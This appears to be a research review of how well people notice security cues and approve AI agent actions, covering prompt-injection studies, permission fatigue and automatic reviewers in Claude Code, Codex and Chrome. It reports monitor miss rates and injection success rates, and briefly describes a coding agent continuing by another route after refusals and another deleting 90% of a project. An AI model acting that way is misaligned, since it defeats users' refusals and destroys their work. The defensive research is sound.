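P(looked) × P(understood, given looked) ≈ 0.175 × 0.30 ≈ 0.05

So a user would both look at a permission and fully understand it about one time in twenty. That estimate is probably too low, because the scoring was strict, another third of all answers were partly right, and people saw each permission without the app it belonged to. When participants in the observed group explained the permissions of an app they used, about a quarter showed competent understanding. A fifth could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of a permission.

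Web addresses are hard to understand even when people give them their full attention. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed 94 people about 19 addresses each, without the pages, and asked whose site each one led to. Participants answered correctly for 93% of the real addresses but only 40% of the disguised ones.

Web addresses are hard to read because the owner's name comes at the end of the domain name. In one of the paper's examples, the address "bank.com.acct.balanc.es" belongs to whoever owns balanc.es, but a reader who starts from the left sees "bank.com" first. People identified only 31% of addresses disguised this way, compared with 70% of those with a misspelled name. All but three of the 94 participants said they knew how to read a web address, but 69 mainly looked for the name of an organization, which an attacker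 can put almost anywhere in the address, and only 15 mainly looked for the domain name.

To help users, browsers use aids such as making the domain name darker than the rest of the address. People got 61% of the answers right with these and similar aids, and 56% without them. Reynolds and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which only 32% of participants looked at the address bar when shown a whole page.

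Better presentation can help more when it explains what an action will do. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people answered 57% of the comprehension questions correctly with the conventional prompt and 82% with the ledger. They still sometimes misunderstood the ledger, even though it was designed for the decision they were making.

### Comparing long codes

Some checks require comparison but no understanding. Before paying an invoice, someone might compare the account number on the screen with the one on paper. Cryptocurrency users do this with wallet addresses, which are long strings of letters and digits with no recognizable words. Wallets abbreviate these addresses, and *There Will Be Spam* (2026), a study of automated transactions, notes that users often rely on the first and last characters alone.

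In an attack called address poisoning, thieves exploit this habit:

1. The attacker generates many addresses and watches the public record of payments for addresses that resemble them.
2. When someone pays a friend at such an address, the attacker sends that person a payment from the look-alike. It may be worth nothing, or a tiny amount.
3. Both addresses now appear in the person's payment history.
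4. The next time the person wants to pay the friend, they may copy the attacker's address from the history.

Making a look-alike is cheap because the attacker has to match only the characters that people check. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its standard opening, each with 16 possible values. To match *c* particular characters, the attacker needs on average:

attempts = 16ᶜ

Matching the first four and last four characters of a 40-character address would take about 4.3 billion attempts. A computer that generates a million addresses a second would need a little over an hour. Matching all 40 characters would take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. In *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) simulated the search on different kinds of hardware and found a large group of attackers who appear to use graphics processors, which can make many attempts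 at once.

If users also checked just two characters from the middle, a look-alike address made to match the ends would pass only one time in 256. But the wallet usually hides the middle, and people tend to check what they can see. *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (2024) confirmed about $90 million in losses from these thefts and found that four groups controlled 98% of the look-alike addresses. These totals show that people make this mistake when their own money is at stake, but not how often, because nobody knows how many users noticed the false address and ignored it.

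The attack also shows the danger of treating exposure as permission. The look-alike address seems familiar because it is in the user's own history, but the attacker put it there. An agent told to "pay the same address as last time" could also pay the attacker if it searched the history for a similar address. The wallet could prevent this by keeping a separate list of addresses the user has deliberately paid and checking every character of the address against that list.

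### Noticing that an agent has been misled

An agent's user often sees only the result, not the material behind it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attacker has misled their agent. They built nine simulated scenarios, including choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and planning a trip. In each, the attacker had tampered with what the agent read, what it remembered or the tools it used. The 303 participants each worked through three scenarios with the agent's help, then answered questions about whether anything had seemed wrong.

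In the study, 8.6% of participants perceived the deception and 2.7% correctly identified it. To count as perceiving it, a participant only had to answer "yes" or "unsure" when the researchers asked about anything unusual or questionable. To count as identifying it, the participant also had to describe correctly how the attack worked. The second standard is demanding, since a user who only suspects a problem can still stop and investigate.

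Both figures cover only the participants who got the weakest of three warnings. The 8.6% also seems to be a share of tasks, not people. The paper's results table lists 183 people in this group, who would have done 549 tasks at three each, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes three groups of about 100 each. Across all the warnings, the rate was 14.1%. The paper also classes 85 of the 303 participants as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

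The headline figures therefore exaggerate the problem somewhat, but people still missed about six attacks in seven. The true detection rate may be lower than 14.1%. Every task contained an attack, so the study cannot show how many people would have answered "unsure" if nothing had been wrong.

#### Which warnings helped

| Warning | Tasks in which people noticed something |
|---|---|
| A general disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
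| An icon and a reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A pop-up that interrupted the user when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24% of people shown the disclaimer noticed it. Correct identification appears to have risen from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the pop-up, although the paper labels these figures inconsistently.

The pop-up helped most when people could check the agent's work easily. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised the share who noticed something from about 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web searches, but only from 8% to 15% for trip planning and from 9% to 15% for email. Each pop-up figure probably comes from about 20 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Li and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. Someone can spot a bad cover letter by reading it, but has to look up the price elsewhere to spot an inflated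 fare.

Even when a pop-up appeared at the suspicious moment, people reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks. Some who missed an attack trusted the system more because they took the warnings as a sign that it was well protected. The people who read about phishing warnings before the picture-in-picture experiment made a similar mistake.

#### Whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues report that people with advanced technical expertise noticed fewer attacks than other participants, 6.8% compared with 9.6% in the disclaimer group. The same pattern appeared with the other two warnings. The researchers suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume that it works properly.

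The evidence for this is weak, though. If the percentages count tasks, experts noticed something in 44 of 357 (12.3%) and everyone else in 84 of 552 (15.2%). If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in five. The results do suggest that technical skill offers little protection. People who rated themselves highly at spotting problems with AI also did no better than those who did not.

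### Watching an agent work

The participants in that experiment had to find out that an attacker had misled their agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied dark patterns, a more ordinary problem. These are page designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each, and had 22 people do eight tasks alone and oversee OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

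Overseeing the agent generally helped people avoid dark patterns. They did so more often for ten of the 16 designs and less often for two, and everyone avoided the other four both times. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its table does not support this. For settings preselected against the user's interests, the share of people who avoided the problem rose from 33% to 80%.

People noticed slightly less of what was on the page when overseeing the agent than when working alone. In 66% of cases, people overseeing the agent said they had not noticed a dark pattern, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people follow the agent's path and stop looking at the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish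 bags, then looked at the page again and thought they might be too small.

People avoided more dark patterns even though they noticed fewer, because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This is a sensible way to supervise, but it works only when the agent behaves oddly. If the agent picks the non-refundable room without doing anything unusual, the user has no cue to intervene.

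The experiment may also overstate the benefit. Participants watched recordings of the agent and lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas a real user who stops the agent still needs a hotel room. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, which means that many of the changes reflect a difference of two or three people.

The display itself took up attention. It showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed steps. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent is doing leaves less time for reading the page. But when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action first.

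### Attention follows the task

People who overlook one thing on a screen often examine another closely. In the group that Felt and colleagues observed, 22 of 25 people read an app's reviews before installing it, but few looked at its permissions. Reviews help people choose a good app, which was their goal, and an app installs just as well if they skip the permissions.

Tang and colleagues found a similar contrast among people working alone. When a website slipped an extra item into the shopping basket, 70% avoided buying it. When a website disguised relevant information or made it look unimportant, only 20% found it and took it into account. An extra item conflicts with the task of buying one product, while a clause about data does not interfere with the purchase.

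People are rarely working on security itself, so security information usually competes for attention with whatever they are trying to finish. One participant in Li and colleagues' study explained missing the alerts by saying, "I was more focused on solving problems." In Schechter and colleagues' study, bank customers could log in normally without their picture, so nothing interrupted them or gave them a reason to think about its absence.

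The word "non-refundable" is easy to miss for the same reason as a security warning. The user wants a room for two nights, and the cheaper rate provides one. The word matters only if their plans change, which they are probably not thinking about while booking. Wrong dates would be easier to notice because they would conflict with the task immediately.

Being focused on another task does not explain every failure. In a study by Reynolds and colleagues, participants had nothing to do except read addresses, and they still misread most of the disguised ones. Drawing attention to an address therefore won't help much if the person doesn't know which part identifies the owner.

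### How far the experiments apply

People may take more care outside the laboratory. Schechter and colleagues tested this by comparing people who used their own bank accounts with people who played a role. Eight of the 22 people using their own accounts entered their passwords despite a full-page warning, compared with 22 of the 35 role-players. The overall difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. Experiments with invented accounts and imaginary purchases therefore probably exaggerate how often people ignore an obvious warning.

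When the signs were less obvious, the role made little difference. Almost everyone entered their password even though the chosen picture was missing, whether or not the account was their own. Telling role-players that their character cared about security didn't help. Of those told this, 12 of 17 ignored the full-page warning, compared with 10 of 18 who were not told this.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people miss small signs. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a large field experiment on the signs that browsers use to identify websites. Reynolds and colleagues cite it as showing that the special display for verified companies does not help people judge who runs a site. The losses from address poisoning also came from real payments.

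Some of the screens in these studies are out of date. Dhamija and colleagues used the first version of Firefox, and Android now asks for many permissions when an app first needs them, so the exact percentages should not guide the design of a current agent. The general pattern seems more durable because, on very different screens, people were still misreading addresses in 2020 and failing to notice when agents had been misled in 2026.

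Some features of the experiments make people look more careful than they are. Dhamija and colleagues told participants to look for fakes. The experiments with AI agents lasted about an hour at most, too short to show much of how attention tends to fall when the same prompt keeps returning.

### What to leave to the user

For the hotel booking, the evidence supports giving the user some checks and software the others.

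| Detail | Can the agent rely on the user to check it? | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, dates and number of rooms | Fairly well, because a mistake conflicts with the plan | Show them in large type |
| Total price | Probably, if it is the final total | Show one figure with all fees included |
| Cancellation terms | Only if they are part of the choice | Offer the refundable and non-refundable rates side by side |
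| The hotel's web address | No | Compare it with the site where the user started |
| Ana's email address | The name, but not every letter | Compare it with the address book |
| A missing security sign | No | Block the action or interrupt the user |
| Whether someone has misled the agent | No | Limit what the agent can do and check its actions independently |

People notice what is on a screen fairly well, but not reliably. Three in ten people working alone failed to deal with the extra item in their basket, and none of these experiments tested whether people notice a wrong date or price in an agent's preview. A user might approve the wrong weekend if the rest of the booking looks right. The browser could compare the dates with the user's calendar or the original request and point out any difference.

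What the user has to do also matters. If the agent has already picked a rate and asks for confirmation, the user can confirm without reading the terms. If the agent instead asks whether they want the non-refundable room for €240 or the refundable one for €285, the difference in terms is part of the question, though a user can still pick the cheaper rate without thinking about it. Many of Tang and colleagues' participants wanted to make such choices themselves, and one asked for the agent's top three options.

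## How repeated requests wear approval down

A user may compare the two hotel rates carefully the first time an agent asks for approval, but press "Pay" without reading by the twentieth booking. Psychologists call this habituation, the decline in a person's response to a stimulus that keeps recurring. A habituated user differs from someone who has never looked at the address bar, because the habituated user once read the prompt and may still know exactly what it is for. Habituation to permission requests results in consent fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many requests.

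### Habituation in the brain

According to a common theory, the brain builds a model of a warning the first time a person sees it. When the warning appears again, the brain automatically compares it with the model and responds less if the two match. A warning that looks different gets more attention. The model also fades with time, so the response should partly recover after a break from the warning.

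In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured the brain's response to repeated warnings with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

That research did not follow people from one day to the next, so it couldn't show whether a night's rest undoes the effect. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) describes a study that scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. The researchers added new pictures every day to separate habituation from tiredness.

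On average, people's eyes stopped at 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. In the brain scans, the recovery was no longer detectable by the fifth day, although with 15 people a small recovery would be easy to miss.

Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation is an automatic response rather than wilful carelessness. If so, telling users to pay attention probably won't help much. But less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, since a person can recognize a warning at a glance and still obey it. The participants also saw 160 warnings in about 15 minutes, far more than most people see in a day.

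### Three weeks of app permissions

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment that tested decisions at a more realistic pace. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. The students had instructions not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. All of them had passed a quiz on these permissions, so they knew the rule when they began.

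Participants saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. The warnings always looked the same for one group, while for the other the design changed among 16 versions with different colours, symbols and animations.

| Warning design | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Varied | 87% | 76% |

The researchers' statistical model shows how the decline builds up. If *n* is the number of warnings a person has already seen, the odds of refusing a risky app are roughly:

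same design: ln(odds) = 2.08 − 0.027*n*

varied design: ln(odds) = 2.32 − 0.012*n*

The average participant saw 71 warnings. At that point, the equation for identical warnings gives a 54% chance of refusing a risky app, close to the observed 55%, and the equation for varied warnings gives 81%, somewhat above the observed 76%. If the trends continued, the chance of refusing would fall to 50% after about 77 identical warnings or 193 varied ones. A busy coding agent can produce that many prompts in a day or two. Its users would have less time to recover between prompts than the participants did, so their chance of refusing could fall faster.

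Some of the decline may not be habituation. The apps were actually safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and may have learned that the rule didn't matter. But both groups had safe apps, so this doesn't explain why the group with varied warnings refused 21 percentage points more of the risky apps at the end. Varying the design therefore seems to slow habituation without stopping it. The advantage lasted all three weeks, but the experiment was too short to show whether it would last for months.

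### When design matters more than repetition

Habits can also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate, such as a licence agreement. People can therefore respond to a new prompt out of habit the first time they see it. In a laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarize, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and over half of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

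However, there is good evidence that users don't ignore every warning. In a large 2013 field study of ordinary browsing, Akhawe and Felt found that the share of people who clicked through browser warnings depended strongly on the warnings' design.

The same study found signs of fatigue. People were most likely to click through the most common error about a site's encrypted connection, and they clicked through it fastest. Habituation would explain this, but so would people having correctly learned that this error was usually harmless.

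### What happens with coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer, produce many more permission prompts than a phone does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

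A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they read some requests closely. But they may reject a plan to improve it, and a single command offers less to improve.

A better test includes a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

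This drop looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the beginning. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer. About 83% approved the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, although habits from earlier work might.

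#### The same reviewers over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers for up to seven months. Each had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of these reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

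Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. The drop in comments fits both explanations, since better code also needs fewer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of people reviewing AI-written code, likewise found a change in behaviour but no decline in the language of the reviews. It is therefore fairly clear that experienced reviewers approve more, but less clear that they approve too much.

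#### Damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Most described confirmed damage or leaks, and the rest described software weaknesses or attacks that researchers had demonstrated. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. A few reports involved both.

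Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. But some users may have turned prompts off from the start because they wanted speed or trusted the agent. Failures of user review were also less common than mistakes by the model, which played a part in 168 reports, or failures of the software around it, which played a part in 218. The reports cover only cases that someone made public, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

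Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any code. Even an alert user who reads the whole prompt can't tell from it what the command will do.

#### What programmers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

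Just under half of respondents (47.7%) believed that they read requests carefully, which is probably too high because it is self-reported. Many also said they adjusted their attention to the risk. About 77% said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. The sample came largely from professional contacts and social media, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents.

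### One harmful request in a thousand

Even attentive users have trouble when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and one is harmful. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a conventional prompt approved 91.7% of legitimate requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones. At those rates:

harmless requests refused = 999 × (1 − 0.917) ≈ 83

harmful requests stopped = 1 × (1 − 0.550) = 0.45

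The user refuses about 184 harmless requests for every harmful one they stop. Someone who approved everything would make the right decision 99.9% of the time, compared with about 92% for someone who read the prompts. So users are right when they conclude from experience that refusing is nearly always a mistake.

Users also spend time on each decision, a median of 16.3 seconds in the experiment. At that rate, 1,000 decisions take about four and a half hours, which works out to ten hours for each harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile to keep a drive from being wiped, but not to keep a temporary file from being overwritten.

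These rates come from a test in which half the requests were harmful, so people in ordinary use would probably refuse less often. Anthropic's figures roughly indicate how much this could matter, although they combine the refusal rate of ordinary users with the results of paid testers.

| Rates used | Harmless requests refused per 1,000 | Harmful requests stopped, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 83 | 0.45 |
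| Anthropic, all testers | 30 | 0.14 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 30 | 0.05 |

#### Asking until someone says yes

Attackers deliberately use repeated requests to get approval. Many companies send an approval request to an employee's phone when someone logs in with the employee's password. An attacker who has stolen the password can keep trying to log in, triggering a new request each time, until the employee accepts one by mistake or just to stop the requests. In 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems after a contractor accepted one of many such requests.

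If each request has a small chance *p* of being accepted, the chance that at least one of *k* requests succeeds is:

P(at least one acceptance) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each request has a 2% chance of being approved, 50 requests have about a 64% chance of getting at least one approval. Fatigue would raise the chance of approval as the requests continue, but the attack works even if that chance stays at 2%.

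Many login systems now show a number on the login screen and require the employee to type it into their phone. An employee who is not logging in doesn't see the number, so they can't approve the request with a reflexive tap.

An agent that repeats a refused request in slightly different words gets the same advantage as the attacker, even if it is only trying to finish its task. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking after several refusals but kept working, apparently by another route. The software around the agent could treat a refusal as final for that goal unless the user reopens the question. That requires information a "Deny" button doesn't usually provide, namely whether the user objected to one command or to the whole approach.

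### Why "always allow" is poor evidence of trust

Many prompts offer a way to stop the interruptions, such as "Always allow" or "Don't ask again". People may click it because they trust the agent or because they are tired of being asked, and it is hard to tell which from the click. Salerno and colleagues make the same point about repeated approvals, which may reflect habit or a deadline rather than a lasting preference. This ambiguity is a problem for any system that reuses past consent.

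A "don't ask again" button can cover much more than the action the user has just seen. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from Codex requesting permission to replace one word in one file. One option was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The sed -i command edits files directly, so the permission could apply to very different changes in other files.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some of these commands. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing everything.

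A permission can also outlast its purpose. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, switched off its protection against deletion so the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to allow deletion for the first task, but that did not show they wanted to keep allowing it afterward.

The same could happen with the hotel. Suppose the agent asks before opening each room's page, and on the sixth prompt the user clicks "Always allow on this site". If the permission also covers payments, the agent can buy the non-refundable room without asking. The user probably only wanted to look at rooms without interruption. A permission the user set up beforehand, with no task waiting, would be better evidence of what they wanted. Even then, it should list the actions it covers and expire when the task ends.

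### Slowing the decline

#### Asking less often

Showing fewer prompts is probably the best-supported remedy. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. In the app-store experiment, the odds of refusing a risky app roughly doubled after a day or more without warnings, though the estimate is uncertain.

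Deciding which prompts to remove is difficult. Actions that the user can easily undo, such as editing a file that has a backup, are good candidates. Reading can do harm that the user can't undo, because an agent that has read a password may pass it on. Even so, 98.1% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to allow read-only access. Some other safeguard also has to replace whatever protection a removed prompt gave, though that protection is small if people catch only 5% to 17% of dangerous commands.

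#### Grouping decisions

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets an agent work without changing the user's real files:

1. The agent runs its commands, and YoloFS keeps all the resulting changes separate.
2. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and undo its own mistakes.
3. If the agent tries to read something sensitive, such as a login key, YoloFS asks the user first.
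4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes together and accepts or rejects them.

The agents corrected the problem themselves in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual and needed less input from the user.

Reviewing actual changes is also easier than predicting what a command will do. But one "yes" now covers much more, and a tired user may skim a long list. About 42% of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A user would therefore be more likely to notice the three remaining harmful changes at the top of a short list than in the middle of a long one.

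Grouping requests works best for actions the system can hold back. The agent could draft Ana's email and let the user check it along with the booking details. It must ask before making a non-refundable payment.

#### Delays

Briefly disabling the approval button prevents accidental clicks, as the clickjacking experiments showed. But the prompt is still familiar, and users can look elsewhere during the delay instead of reading it. A three-second delay on 200 prompts a day would also waste ten minutes and give people another reason to choose "Always allow". A delay makes more sense for rare actions that the user can't undo, since waiting a few seconds now and then is only a minor inconvenience.

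#### Varied designs

The app-store experiment is good evidence that changing a prompt's appearance helps for at least three weeks. Moving the buttons may help too. In an earlier laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in random positions. But a change such as a brighter colour doesn't add information that the prompt lacks, and frequent changes would irritate people who see dozens of prompts a day.

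Varied designs may also make fake prompts more convincing. If the real prompt looks different every day, users have less reason to doubt an unfamiliar-looking imitation. A browser could avoid this by keeping the frame and position constant and changing only the content, based on what is unusual about the request. For a non-refundable hotel booking, the largest text might read "You can't get this €240 back", while for a refundable one it would be the hotel's name.

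## Inferring permission from the task and from written rules

Changing how a prompt looks slows consent fatigue, but the user still has to answer every prompt. An agent can ask less often if its permission comes from what the user requested or decided earlier. The request can set the limits, or a separate model can compare each action with the request. Software can also extend earlier approvals, apply rules the user wrote, or predict what the user would say. All of these methods take less of the user's attention than a prompt for every action, but some take more than they seem to.

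### Permission from the request

Many websites give agents access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the user's password. OAuth permissions normally cover kinds of action, so an agent asked to "transfer $100 to Bob" needs permission to make transfers, and that permission isn't limited to $100 or to Bob. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose PAuth, a system in which a request authorizes only the operations needed to carry it out.

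In their main example, the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user reviews the request and signs it, so the agent can't change the text.
2. The agent sends the signed text to both banks.
3. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. This model has no access to web pages or email, so planted text can't reach it.
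4. Ordinary software works out from the program which calls the bank should expect.
5. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 and signs the figure together with a record of the call that produced it.
6. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and pays.

In symbols, Chase accepts the payment only if:

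balance > 1,000, amount = balance ÷ 4, and recipient = the user's Citi card

If a hijacked agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific payment.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth let all 100 tasks run without prompting the user and stopped all 634 calls. Approving each call by hand would have required many prompts, since 44 of the tasks took at least three calls.

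However, the researchers had first rewritten the vague tasks. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without a question and 29 did not. One original task was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. The rewritten version gave the colleague's name, her email address and two channels.

In real use, the agent can look up such details and propose a fuller request with its additions highlighted, which the user then reviews and signs. This is a preview of the whole task and has the usual weaknesses of a preview. If an attacker has put the wrong email address in the user's contacts file, that address will appear in the highlighted text, and many users would sign the request. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that users carefully review every task. PAuth requires far fewer reviews, one per task instead of one per action, but it still depends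 on users reading carefully.

A mistake in the translation usually leads to an unnecessary question, because the bank refuses any call it does not expect. One of the paper's examples seems to contain such a mistake. The user wants a standing order for rent to go to a new landlord, but the printed check looks for an order that already pays the new landlord. Taken literally, the check would miss the existing order to the old landlord, and the bank would ask the user. A mistake is more dangerous if the agent and the server misread a request in the same way, because the check would then pass. For example, both might take "book the hotel" to mean "book the cheapest room".

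The hotel request leaves the rate open, so PAuth should prompt the user for it. A user who wrote "book the cheapest refundable double room if the total is under €300" would have answered in advance. PAuth handled a similar shopping task, in which the bank worked out the permitted payment from the shop's signed prices and cart total. But the hotel would have to adopt PAuth, and the hotel would read the whole request, including the part about Ana. PAuth also trusts each server about its own data, so it can't protect the user if the hotel falsely calls a room refundable.

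### Models that check other models

An automatic reviewer is a model that decides whether an action fits the user's request. It works without any changes to websites, which is probably why it has reached commercial products first.

Parker describes Chrome's version, the User Alignment Critic. After the planning model chooses an action, the critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and approves or vetoes the action. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback so the planning model can try again. If attempts keep failing, the planning model can return control to the user.

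Because the critic doesn't see the page, text planted there can't reach it directly, but it also has less information for judging an action. It could match submitting a booking form to the request "book the hotel", but the metadata might not show that the room is non-refundable. Parker gives no error rate, so it is unclear how often the critic misses a bad action or vetoes a good one.

Anthropic has published more about auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something harmful, or the content the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower one re-examines whatever it flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three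 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

| What the classifier judged | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | Missed 11% |
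| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | Missed 7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These cases are still the most relevant to permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. An agent makes the same kind of leap when it takes "book the hotel" as permission to book a non-refundable room.

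Even so, the classifier compares well with people. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier with a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% false-negative rate would block about four harmless requests and stop the harmful one 83% of the time. At the rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with a conventional prompt would refuse 83 harmless requests and stop the harmful one 45% of the time. This comparison is rough because the rates come from different kinds of requests.

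Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and caught only six of the 116 that the classifier let through. Adding a prompt after the classifier would therefore have caught few additional dangerous commands. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Tests of prompt injection can make a reviewer look more effective than it is. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 attacks on each of several models, and none succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on. However, only 0.09% succeeded against them without any reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's Codex show more clearly what a reviewer can add. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when it used automatic review. Both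 products have changed since that test in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex reviewer that replaces the user only when the agent requests to act outside its sandbox, which sets fixed limits on file and network access. In a March 2026 sample of internal use, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If every action inside the sandbox went ahead, only about 8% of actions reached the reviewer (0.07 ÷ 0.9). These figures show how rarely the reviewer blocks an action, but they don't show whether its decisions are right, since approving every request would raise both rates.

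Automatic review saves users a lot of attention, but they may never learn what the reviewer accepted as their consent. Michael and Roesner argue that a permission system must make clear when a language model makes the decision. This openness matters more as automatic review spreads beyond programmers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans.

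### Extending an earlier approval

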